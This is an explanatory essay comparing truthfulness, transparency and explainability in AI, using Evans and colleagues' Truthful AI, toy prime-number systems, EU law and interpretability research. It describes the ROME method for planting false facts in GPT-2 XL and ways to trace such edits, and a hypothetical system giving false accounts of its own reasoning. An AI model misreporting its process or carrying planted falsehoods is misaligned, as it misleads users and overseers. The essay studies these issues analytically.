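# Truthfulness, transparency and explainability in AI: how they differ and how they connect

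## What do truthfulness, transparency and explainability mean for an AI system?

Truthfulness, transparency and explainability are different properties that researchers, companies and lawmakers ask of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, though the words are often used interchangeably. Truthfulness concerns whether a system's statements match the world. A system is transparent to people who understand how it works in enough detail to predict what it will do. Explainability concerns giving reasons that suit a particular audience, since a reason that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a patient or a judge.

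An AI system can be truthful, transparent or explainable without having the other two properties. Suppose a homeowner sends a system a photo of a wall and asks whether she can knock it down, and the system replies that the wall supports the floor above. The reply is true if the wall does support that floor. Whether engineers could trace the reply through the system's computations, and predict its reply about the wall next door, depends on what they know. Whether the homeowner can get reasons she understands depends partly on her. A builder who opens up the plaster will find out whether the reply was true, but not how the system produced it.

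### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, wrote about systems that make statements in ordinary language on a wide range of topics, as chatbots do. Their view of truth is the common-sense one, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. With $S$ standing for any statement, they define three properties:

$$\text{Truthful} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is true}(S))$$

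$$\text{Honest} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

$$\text{Undeluded} := \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is true}(S))$$

A truthful system states only what is true, an honest system states only what it believes, and an undeluded system believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but neither property is enough alone. Suppose a plane passes overhead and a system mistakes it for a bird. If it reports a bird, it is honest but wrong. If it reports a plane, perhaps because its designers tried to make it mislead somebody and failed, it has made a true statement dishonestly.

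These definitions are strict. Hardly any system that makes many statements will get all of them right, so Evans and colleagues also call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. They also treat being undeluded as a matter of degree. They keep the strict definition of honesty because they think it may be possible to build a system that never contradicts its own beliefs.

Evans and colleagues leave open how to decide what an AI system believes, but they expect a good method to meet two conditions. The ascribed beliefs should predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently, and they should correspond to the computations that cause that behaviour. Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether GPT-3, an OpenAI language model prominent at the time, had any beliefs in this sense.

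That uncertainty is one reason why they prefer a standard of truthfulness to a standard of honesty. An examiner can check a statement for truth by comparing it with the world, but checking it for honesty requires looking inside the system, and a developer who wanted to escape the check could build a system in which nobody can locate a belief. Training that rewards both honesty and some profitable falsehood can also push a system towards believing the falsehood, after which it passes every test of honesty. In a large product with many components, it can also become unclear who is responsible, much as a company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be false. This argument seems right about what public rules should target, but it requires examiners to know what is true, and on hard questions nobody may know.

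### Why the standard is the negligent falsehood

We usually expect a truthful person not only to avoid falsehoods but also to answer the question, admit what she does not know, and not mislead with carefully chosen facts. Evans and colleagues call a system broadly truthful if it meets nearly all such expectations. They would like AI systems to be broadly truthful, but they doubt that anyone could define these expectations precisely enough to hold a developer to them. A narrowly truthful system only has to avoid stating falsehoods, whatever the reason for the statement and however a particular listener interprets it. Evans and colleagues use "truthful" on its own in this narrow sense.

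Even the narrow target needs two adjustments before it can serve as a standard. First, the people who check a system do not always know what is false, so they can object only to statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The threshold depends on context. A claim that is more likely true than not may still be unacceptable if the system presented it as certain. Second, it would be unfair to penalise a system if all the information suggested that its statement was true, or if no AI of the day could have recognised the problem. The adjusted standard is the *negligent falsehood*, a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. To judge negligence, an assessor weighs the information the system had, the ability of contemporary AI to understand the topic, and the standards of evidence that suit the field.

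Even when prompted to answer accurately, GPT-3 could assert that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The same error would be hard to excuse in a system now. But if a system repeats a measurement that every reference work accepts, and a laboratory overturns it a year later, the system has stated a falsehood without being negligent. The standard automatically becomes stricter as AI improves, because better systems can recognise more falsehoods.

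A rule against every falsehood that an AI system could have recognised covers both careless falsehoods and lies, so nobody has to identify which are lies. Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. Unlike the usual definition of a human lie, this one does not depend on belief or intention.

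A system that states nothing meets the standard perfectly, because the standard applies only to statements the system makes. This is deliberate, since a duty to avoid falsehoods should almost never require a system to disclose anything. A truthful system can therefore keep a confidence or decline a question beyond its competence. But a system that never says anything is useless, so Evans and colleagues want developers to pursue truthfulness and usefulness together. They compare the two aims to soundness and completeness in logic, where a sound system proves only truths and a complete one proves all of them.

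The less obvious drawback of the narrow standard is that it permits a system to mislead by stating some truths and leaving out others. A user can partly remedy this by asking further questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge the earlier statement misleading. The system may decline to answer that too, but she can draw her own conclusion from a refusal.

All of this concerns the statements a system makes in use, which may differ from those it made in testing. *Distribution shift* occurs when the inputs a system receives differ from those on which its developers trained or tested it, as when a model trained on scholarly questions about politics has to process a Twitter quarrel or number theory. A *robustly truthful* system stays truthful through such changes and under hostile questioning. It rarely states a negligent falsehood, and when it does, it withdraws or corrects the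 statement once somebody asks about it.

### What happens inside a language model

Transparency, unlike truthfulness, requires knowledge of a system's inner workings. The system is usually a language model, the kind behind today's chatbots. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights* or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network gets good at its task, which at first is mainly predicting the next piece of a text. No programmer writes the weights by hand or decides what any one of them is for.

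When someone types a question, the model splits the text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists from those of the layer before. The model uses the output of the last layer to predict the next token, adds that token to the text, and repeats the calculation, building the answer one token at a time. The numbers computed during this process are the model's *activations*. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next, activations are different for every input.

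Many models write a *chain of thought* before they answer, in which they work through the problem step by step. People can read this text, but they cannot read the model's activations. The model produces a chain of thought token by token, like any other output, so researchers have to establish how it relates to the underlying computation.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads some property from a model's activations. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built probes for truth in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They ran simple statements labelled "true" or "false" through a model, recorded the activations at the last token in one chosen layer, and fitted a classifier to predict the label from those activations alone. In the simplest case, the classifier looks for a flat boundary between the true statements and the false ones. On statements about animals, all four of their types of probe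 separated true from false perfectly in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. As a control, they gave the same network random weights, and the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes had therefore found something that training put into the model. It is harder to say whether that was a belief or something that merely goes along with true sentences of this sort.

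*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. A researcher might add a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer, without changing the weights, and see how the answers differ. A probe can show that the activations contain information about truth, while steering tests whether changing the activations affects what the model states.

### Transparency

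Evans and colleagues define an AI system as transparent if people understand its mechanisms in detail and can use that understanding to predict its behaviour. Even experts with full access to an opaque system cannot understand it this well. *Interpretability* is the research that tries to make opaque systems transparent.

Prediction is an important part of this definition because a neatly labeled diagram of a network ("geography happens here") may make someone feel that she understands the system even if she cannot predict what it will do with an input nobody has tried. Developers always know how they trained a system and how it behaved in the cases they looked at. If the system is transparent, they also know how it gathers evidence and arrives at a statement, which could lead them to untried cases in which it would state falsehoods. This understanding comes in degrees, and for a neural network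 the most complete form would be an account of what each neuron contributes, if anything.

Policy documents often use "transparency" in a different sense. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of an intergovernmental set of principles for AI, says the term has several meanings and puts disclosure first: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. It also covers information about how developers build, train and deploy the system, but generally not source code or proprietary datasets. A company could fully meet such a principle with a model that its own engineers do not understand. Conversely, a bank that scores loans with a short, secret list of rules has a system that is transparent to its staff but undisclosed to everyone else.

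Publishing the weights does not close the gap either. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) distinguish open-weight models, whose weights outsiders can obtain, from closed-weight models, whose internal states remain inaccessible. Outside researchers need this access to record activations, train probes or try steering. But anyone who downloads DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, gets 671 billion parameters, each of which is a number. A trained model does not store its training data as readable text, and its weights do not link back to the sources.

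*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes transparency as a relation between information and its audience, rather than a property of a system. In its example, a machine-learning engineer can read a list of the probabilities that a model gave to each token, but the same list is opaque to a compliance officer who must certify that the model does not invent medical claims. This view is reasonable, and it explains much of the confusion between transparency and explainability. Yet it also matters a great deal whether anybody understands the mechanism. A better display or a helpful colleague would solve the compliance officer's problem, but neither can explain a mechanism that the experts don't yet understand.

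### Explainability

A system is explainable if someone can give reasons for its outputs that a stated audience can follow. The reasons may come from the system itself, from a separate tool or from the people who run it. Some researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, but Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish them. They define interpretability as a passive property, the extent to which people can directly understand a model's internals, and explainability as the active process of producing reasons.

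Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. A *process explanation* describes how the system actually reached its answer, for example by finding the claim on Wikipedia or following a particular algorithm. A *rationalising explanation* shows why the answer is rational to believe, by argument, evidence or proof. Suppose a system states that 9,991 is not a prime number. "It equals 97 times 103" is a complete rationalising explanation, which anyone who can multiply can check. It does not show how the system reached the answer, which may have been by finding the factors, having seen the number in a list, or guessing. If the system guessed, the proof is still valid, but it gives no reason to trust the system's next answer.

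A rationalising explanation is therefore good if its argument holds, while a process explanation is good if it is *faithful*, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation. It describes a system with an extra component, trained on human explanations, that writes out reasons for each decision. This component will produce the kind of explanation a person would write, but nothing in its training ties the text to what the rest of the system did.

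Jacovi and Goldberg show why this matters with the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the system's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it looks right and has legal consequences. Asking people to rate explanations does not measure faithfulness either, since anyone who knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation, and other raters can judge only whether it sounds good.

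An explanation can be useful without being faithful. In another of their invented cases, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. Sun's (2026) thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, or how much an explanation helps people reach their goals, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. It applies all three to highlighted words, free-text reasons and chains of thought.

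Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach. An explanation that people can understand simplifies the process it describes, and a simplification will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, rather than treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a similar distinction. Under its first three principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, the intended recipients should be able to understand them, and the explanation should correctly reflect why or how the system produced the output. The fourth is that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and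 only when it is sufficiently confident. This resembles the option of staying silent. For example, a bird species classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it can't find a bird.

NIST uses the term "explanation accuracy" for the requirement that an explanation reflect the system's process. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement was correct. Suppose a bank's system turns down an applicant who would have repaid the loan, and gives low income as the reason. If low income did drive the score, the explanation is accurate but the decision is wrong. The system could also correctly turn down another applicant but cite his income when it actually relied on his postcode. An auditor would need to check both the decisions and the explanations to find both errors.

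An explanation can also become harder to understand as it becomes more accurate. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a finding in full technical detail to a colleague but only in outline to an undergraduate. The outline serves the student well but leaves out details the colleague would need. NIST therefore allows the measure of accuracy to vary with the audience. Truthfulness differs in this respect, because whether 9,991 is prime does not depend on who is asking.

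### How European law separates them

The European Union's AI Act also deals with transparency and accuracy in separate articles. For high-risk systems, Article 13 covers transparency, which Lucas and colleagues paraphrase as a duty to make outputs interpretable by the intended users, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 13 is thus closer to explainability than to an understanding of mechanisms, and accuracy in Article 15 concerns how well a system performs its task, which may involve no statements at all. Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves their wording unchanged but moves their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI under the product legislation in Annex I. This amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026,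 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A different transparency duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Providers of chatbots and similar systems, whether high-risk or not, must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, for example with a line of text above the chat window, unless the context makes it obvious.

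## Does any of the three properties guarantee another?

Truthfulness would guarantee transparency if no system could be both truthful and opaque. A single counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute that guarantee. The two properties could still be related, since they might usually occur together.

Evans and colleagues give counterexamples to show that neither transparency nor truthfulness guarantees the other. People could understand every step of a system that states many falsehoods. Evans and colleagues also imagine a truthful system whose mechanism no tool can make intelligible. Developers might end up with one by training a very large neural network to imitate truthful people. Asking this system how it works might not make it transparent, even though people could believe its answers. It may not understand its own mechanism or may refuse to discuss it, and neither requires it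 to state a falsehood.

Each of the three properties could guarantee either of the other two, so there are six possible guarantees, and a toy task is enough to test them all. Each system below states whether each whole number from 1 to 1,000 is prime. A prime has exactly two divisors, 1 and itself. So 7 is prime, 9 is not because 3 divides it, and 1 is not because it has only one divisor. The range contains 168 primes.

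### The odd-number rule

System A follows a rule printed on a card: "Odd numbers are prime." It calls every even number not prime. Anyone who reads the card can predict all 1,000 answers, so System A is about as transparent as a system can be. Its explanations are also faithful. If someone asks why it called 9 prime, it replies that 9 is odd and its rule counts odd numbers as prime, which is how it reached that answer.

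Suppose a program labels every odd number from 1 to 1,000 "prime" and every even number "not prime". Its rule is easy to read and faithfully explains every answer, but 334 of the answers are wrong. Only 167 of the 500 odd numbers are prime, so it mislabels the other 333, and it also mislabels 2, the only even prime. Answering "not prime" every time would produce only 168 errors. So neither transparency nor a faithful explanation guarantees truth. A bank's scorecard can likewise be easy to read and still be wrong about an applicant.

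System A's explanation is a bad argument that 9 is prime, because its premise is false. A system that gave sound arguments for all its answers would have to be truthful, since a valid argument from true premises cannot have a false conclusion. But most of the reasons people give fall short of proof, and a good reason of this kind can support a false answer. Suppose a system calls a number $n$ prime whenever $n$ divides $2^n - 2$ exactly. By Fermat's little theorem, every prime passes this test. Of the numbers from 2 to 1,000, 171 pass, and 168 of those are prime. For 341, the system can truthfully say that the number passes and that about 98 per cent of the numbers in this range that pass are prime. That is a good reason to believe that 341 is prime, even though 341 is 11 times 31 and so is not prime.

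A statement can be negligent even if it is rational to believe on the evidence given. The system would still be at fault under the negligent-falsehood standard, because it could easily have tried dividing by 11.

### Correct answers from an unreadable network

System B is a neural network that gets all 1,000 numbers right, but nobody can see how it does so. Like system T, it is truthful but opaque, so truthfulness does not guarantee transparency.

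Truthfulness does not guarantee explainability, because a truthful system can lack both a process explanation and an argument for its answers. System B outputs only "prime" or "not prime", and nobody can describe the process behind either answer. A user can still work out that 899 is not prime because it equals 29 times 31, but arithmetic is unusual in letting users supply the missing argument themselves. If a similar network correctly stated whether it would rain in a particular town a year from today, nobody could explain its process or give much of an argument for its answer.

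System C adds an argument to each of System B's answers. For a number with a divisor other than 1 and itself, it prints one such divisor. For a prime, it prints a complete trial division, and for the number 1 it just cites the definition. If both factors of a number were larger than its square root, their product would be larger than the number, so any non-prime from 4 to 1,000 has a prime factor no greater than 31. There are only eleven primes up to 31, which keeps the trial division short. For 997, System C prints eleven divisions, all of which leave a remainder, and any user who can divide can check them. The user now has a complete rationalising explanation, but the answer still came from a network that nobody can read, and a separate component wrote the divisions afterwards. Explainability therefore does not guarantee transparency.

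The network is unnecessary for numbers this small, because the component that does the divisions could settle every case alone. A network could be useful for numbers hundreds of digits long, which every known method may fail to factor. A computer can multiply two given factors in a moment, so users could check every pair the network gave them, even if nobody understood how it found them.

### An open program that users cannot follow

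Transparency to engineers does not guarantee an explanation for a lay user. Suppose System D performs this same small task with millions of lines of open code and gets every number right. Engineers can trace any answer through the code and predict the next one. A lay user given the same code has all the information but cannot follow it. An engineer could write her a summary, but nothing about the program ensures that anyone will.

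The Court of Justice of the European Union drew this distinction in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. European data protection law entitles people in the customer's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that a company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. By this standard, System D's source code would not count as an explanation for its users.

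The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This suits a credit applicant who wants to know what counted against her, but telling someone that 996 gets a different answer does not help them see why 997 is prime.

### A false account of a correct answer

System E also gets every number right. It tells users that it divided the number by each prime up to the square root. This explanation is easy to follow and describes a sensible method, but System E did no division, because its network had memorized the answers during training. Correct answers about numbers therefore do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

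But System E's statement "I divided 997 by 31" is false. If a standard of truthfulness covers every statement, System E fails it 1,000 times, even though it makes no mistakes about the numbers themselves. Evans and colleagues call claims that a system makes about itself *self-regarding*. Reliable transparency tools would let an assessor check these claims directly. Without them, she has only indirect evidence, such as whether the system generally behaves as if it held the beliefs it claims to hold, which is also how we usually judge whether a person has lied. Evans and colleagues accept that this evidence will often be insufficient, provided that people understand when a system is talking about itself. System E's reports would not meet that condition, because a user is likely to take "I divided 997 by 31" as evidence about 997.

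The Austrian case contained a similar problem. According to the national court, Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer information showing very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not decide whether this had happened, but it held that if the two results did differ, the company had to explain the procedure and principles that led to the actual one. The right is to a process explanation. An argument like System C's would not satisfy it, however sound, because a proof does not describe the procedure the system applied.

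### The eight combinations

None of the three properties guarantees either of the others, though some of the counterexamples depend on who is listening or on what counts as an explanation. Official guidance also treats the properties as separate. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risks, has separate entries for "valid and reliable", "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" systems. NIST considers a system undesirable if it is accurate but opaque, or if it is secure, private and transparent but inaccurate.

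The table gives an example of every combination. "Truthful" here refers only to statements about numbers, "transparent" means transparent to engineers with full access, and "explainable" means the system comes with reasons a lay user can follow.

| Truthful | Transparent | Explainable | Example | What the classification depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A short open program that prints its trial divisions | Very little: the printed work is both the proof and the process |
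| Yes | Yes | No | System D, the vast open program | The audience: engineers can follow it |
| Yes | No | Yes | System C, the unreadable network with arguments attached | The kind of explanation: it has proofs but no account of the process |
| Yes | No | No | System B, the unreadable network alone | The kind of explanation: users can work out proofs, but not the process |
| No | Yes | Yes | System A, the odd-number rule | The kind of explanation: its account of the process is faithful, but its errors have no sound argument |
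| No | Yes | No | System D with one faulty line of code | The audience: engineers can trace the error |
| No | No | Yes | An unreadable network whose trainers had labelled every odd number prime | The kind of explanation: the labels account for the errors in outline, but do not justify them |
| No | No | No | An unreadable network that errs on scattered numbers for reasons nobody knows | Very little where it errs; users can still prove its correct answers |

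The table omits System E because its place depends on which of its statements an assessor judges and what she counts as an explanation. If she judges only its numbers, it belongs beside System C when she counts an intelligible but false account as an explanation, and beside System B when she doesn't. If she also judges its statements about itself, it is no longer truthful.

### Premises that restore a link

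A guarantee that fails on its own may hold once we add further assumptions. The simplest case is honesty, which gives truthfulness once the system is also undeluded. For any statement $S$, the two definitions form a chain:

$$\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is true}(S)$$

This proof works only if both properties hold without exception. Suppose a system has a belief about each of the 1,000 numbers, 990 of these beliefs are true, and it always states what it believes. It is perfectly honest and 99 per cent undeluded, but if users ask only about the other ten numbers, every answer they get will be false. Evans and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately deploy an honest system where its delusions would mislead users most, and that this would be especially easy if its beliefs could be changed on demand. A high rate of true beliefs gives a high rate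 of true statements only if the questions are a fair sample of the beliefs.

Truthfulness guarantees an explanation if the system also knows how it reaches its answers and is willing to answer questions about them. System T could keep its workings to itself because it lacked either the knowledge or the willingness. If it had both and someone asked how it decided that 997 is prime, it would not refuse or reply "I don't know". Because it is truthful, it also could not give a false account like System E's, so it would have to give a true account of the process.

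This could still fail in two ways. First, the system could give a true but useless account, such as "I processed the digits", so it must be willing to answer fully. Users can press it with questions about itself that Evans and colleagues propose, such as "Is that everything you know about the topic?" Second, the user might not be able to follow the account. A complete and true description of a network's computation might be a list of billions of multiplications, so the system needs to know its own workings at a level that people can understand. How much of this self-knowledge real models have is an empirical question.

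Asking a model how it works would be an attractive shortcut for researchers if its answers were truthful, but it is hard to make a model truthful about itself. To the extent that truthfulness depends on people evaluating a system's answers, they can secure it only on subjects where they are able to evaluate them. Evans and colleagues therefore suspect that making a system truthful about its own workings may take a matching amount of progress in transparency, perhaps more than truthfulness about other subjects would take.

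Transparency leads to truthfulness only if the inspector knows the facts. Someone who knows a little arithmetic can list all 334 of System A's errors from its card alone, but someone who believes that odd numbers are prime will read the same card and approve it. Even a competent inspector only exposes the falsehoods. System A will keep calling 9 prime until somebody rewrites the card or stops using it, so preventing falsehoods also requires someone with the power and a reason to intervene.

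The inspector does not always have to know each answer, however. System D's engineers can trust its answer about whether 997 is prime without knowing the answer themselves, if they know that trial division is a correct method and can verify that the program carries it out. Evans and colleagues compare this to checking the axioms of a formal system instead of its theorems, and see it as a possible way to evaluate claims that people could not check independently. The comparison fits arithmetic well because mathematicians know which methods are correct. It would be harder to apply to economics, where experts dispute the methods as well as the conclusions.

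### Is truth a firmer standard than explanation?

If none of the properties guarantees the others, lawmakers have to choose which to require. Evans and colleagues are more optimistic about "bright line" standards, which make it clear when a system has broken them, for truth than for explanation. They argue that AI scientists do not broadly agree on what a good explanation is, and that an explanation may be good for a scientist but not for a layperson. They think there is more agreement about how to judge whether a statement is true, though they say they will not defend this comparison. In a table of the properties of beneficial AI, they mark truthfulness as having a broadly agreed standard, but add a question mark.

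For primes they are plainly right. But the audience matters to truth as well, because nobody can check a statement before settling what it means. Some nineteenth-century mathematicians counted 1 as a prime, and by their definition System A makes 333 errors instead of 334. Evans and colleagues use the example "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it refers to volume. They suggest that assessors score each interpretation separately and weight it by how likely a listener is to adopt it:

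$$\text{accuracy}(S) = \sum_i p_i\,a_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that a listener takes $S$ in sense $i$, and $a_i$ is the accuracy of $S$ in that sense, from 0 to 1. If nine listeners in ten take "biggest" to mean tallest, the statement scores 0.9. An audience of geologists who care about volume would lower the score. The audience affects whether the statement is true only by affecting what it means.

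Whether people can follow an explanation depends on who they are, but whether it is accurate does not. For example, whether System E divided 997 by 31 has the same answer for every audience. A regulator could therefore, in principle, set a firm rule against false accounts of a system's process, which would be a truth standard for statements about the system. This standard can be defined clearly, but assessors often lack the evidence to check whether a statement meets it.

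Even intelligibility becomes a more definite standard when the law specifies who must be able to understand an explanation. Evans and colleagues knew of laws granting a "right to explanation", but thought it would be hard to extend them consistently to many more actions and systems. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since made one such right more precise: the explanation must enable the person affected by a decision to give her point of view and contest the decision. Judges will still disagree about whether a given explanation is concise and intelligible enough. Truth seems to be the more definite standard, but the gap is smaller than a simple comparison suggests, and it is widest for plain statements of fact.

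### Who decides what is true?

Whoever applies a standard of truth may be mistaken or biased. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) observe in *Truth machines* that AI systems are becoming de facto arbiters of truth in healthcare, law and many other fields, although people hold many different views of what truth is and how to approach it. An official body that certified AI statements would add a second arbiter above the AI systems.

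Evans and colleagues raise this danger themselves and mention the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They describe how a bias could become permanent. In a politicised field, someone appoints sympathetic judges, human or AI. Later judges follow the early rulings as precedent, or rely on AI systems that the early judges certified as truthful, so the bias survives long after the people who introduced it have gone. This could easily happen with a question such as whether minimum wages destroy jobs, though not with the list of primes.

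Evans and colleagues mainly reply that evaluators do not have to settle every question, and could penalise only overconfidence where they cannot. A system that flatly stated that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment would be negligent. It could still say that minimum wages do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, and add that many people read the evidence differently. Giving a probability is not enough to avoid overconfidence. In their example, a system that claims to have weighed all the relevant evidence and found that God is exactly 72 per cent likely to exist would be overconfident whatever the figure. They would even allow a system to say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

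Even when evaluators consider a question settled, Evans and colleagues want them to treat many rulings as provisional, return to the evidence instead of relying on precedent, and hear evidence from the developer's side. They would see it as a warning sign if a rule banned an opinion no matter how carefully a system qualified it. They also suggest several evaluating bodies, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia, though they admit that more bodies increase the risk that some group will capture at least one.

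This reply limits the harm an arbiter can do, but somebody still has to decide which questions are settled, and people who disagree about an answer often disagree about whether the question is open. In 1930, most geologists would have called continental drift an error rather than an open question. Under these proposals, a system could at least have said that the continents seemed to move and that most geologists thought otherwise, which is much better than a ban on saying so. But compulsory hedging will mislead users who know that a system is well informed, because they will take its doubts as evidence even when it expresses them only to satisfy an evaluator.

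Evans and colleagues also argue that some rules about AI falsehoods will probably emerge whether or not anyone plans them, so careful thought now makes good rules more likely. This is a stronger reason to study standards than to adopt any particular one soon. They seem to have agreed. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question-and-answer session about the paper, those of them who replied had no specific regulation to recommend yet, and one wanted more groundwork first on building and recognising truthful systems. The replies also mention that, even without an official arbiter, developers have an incentive to keep a system's statements on controversial topics close to what its intended audience already believes.

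Lawmakers would still need an arbiter if they required explanations instead. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that considers its information a trade secret must give it to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the customer may see.

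## How can a system open to inspection still say false things?

The rule "odd numbers are prime" is a toy example, but real systems also make errors that people can inspect. Few of these systems are fully transparent. More often, people understand one part well enough to explain a particular falsehood. For example, a system may store a false fact in a known place, have a mechanism that misfires in a traceable way, give an answer that contradicts its visible reasoning, or follow a readable rule that is too simple for its task.

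### A false fact in a known place

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, planted false facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first looked for where the network retrieves a fact. They gave it a prompt about the Space Needle, which it correctly placed in Seattle, and recorded its activations. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the network could no longer identify the subject. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one of the recorded activations, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

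The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring only the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At the subject's name, the feed-forward parts had a much larger effect than the attention parts.

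Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that feed-forward parts in the middle layers work like a lookup table. A list of numbers that stands for the subject, the key $k$, goes in. Multiplying it by a matrix of weights $W$ gives another list, the value $v$, which carries what the network has learned about that subject. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one such matrix. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

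1. Average the keys that the layer computes for "Space Needle" at the end of various short texts. This gives $k_*$.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes "Paris" the likely answer but hardly changes how the network continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Add a correction to $W$, so that the key retrieves the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}$$

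The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it keeps the disturbance to other facts small. The edit maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ exactly, as intended, because $\hat{W}k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$.

They tested ROME on 7,500 false facts, each on a fresh copy of the network's original weights.

| What Meng and colleagues measured in GPT-2 XL | Before the edit | After the edit |
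|---|---|---|
| False answer more probable than the true one, original wording | 22.2% | 100.0% |
| False answer more probable than the true one, rephrased | 24.7% | 96.4% |
| True answer still more probable for similar subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% |

These scores compare only two answers, so they do not show how often the network would give the false one. The text it generated does show that an edit can spread. After Meng and colleagues inserted the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a claim nobody had inserted. The edit did not spread to the physicist Robert Millikan, whom the network wrongly called an astronomer both before and after.

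The people who made the edit knew which weights they had changed, by how much, and why the network now answered "Paris", but the answer was still false. The network retrieves "Paris" by the same multiplication that used to retrieve "Seattle", and that operation does not distinguish true values from false ones.

An inspector may be able to detect the tampering. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the edit's simple form, a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, can help identify which layer somebody edited, and that the changed weights can also reveal which relation the edit concerned. But an edit that corrected an outdated fact would have the same form, so an inspector can't tell from these traces whether the edit introduced a falsehood.

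A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but it doesn't show that the network had stored the fact there. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store it, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where this kind of tracing locates facts and how editing behaves. This hardly matters for a planted fact, because the experimenters chose where to put it.

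### A mechanism that misfires

The edited network retrieves what its weights contain, but other errors arise because a mechanism works on most inputs and fails on some. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) understood one such mechanism well enough to predict its errors. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero (about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models), so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for *circuits*, small sets of connected parts that carry out a task.

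One task was to close a list with a single bracket, or with two if the list sat inside another list. In the circuit they found, one part detects opening brackets, and an attention part averages the detector's output over all the text so far. A later part produces the double bracket if the average is high enough. In simplified form, the circuit estimates depth as

$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{\text{opening brackets so far}}{\text{tokens so far}}$$

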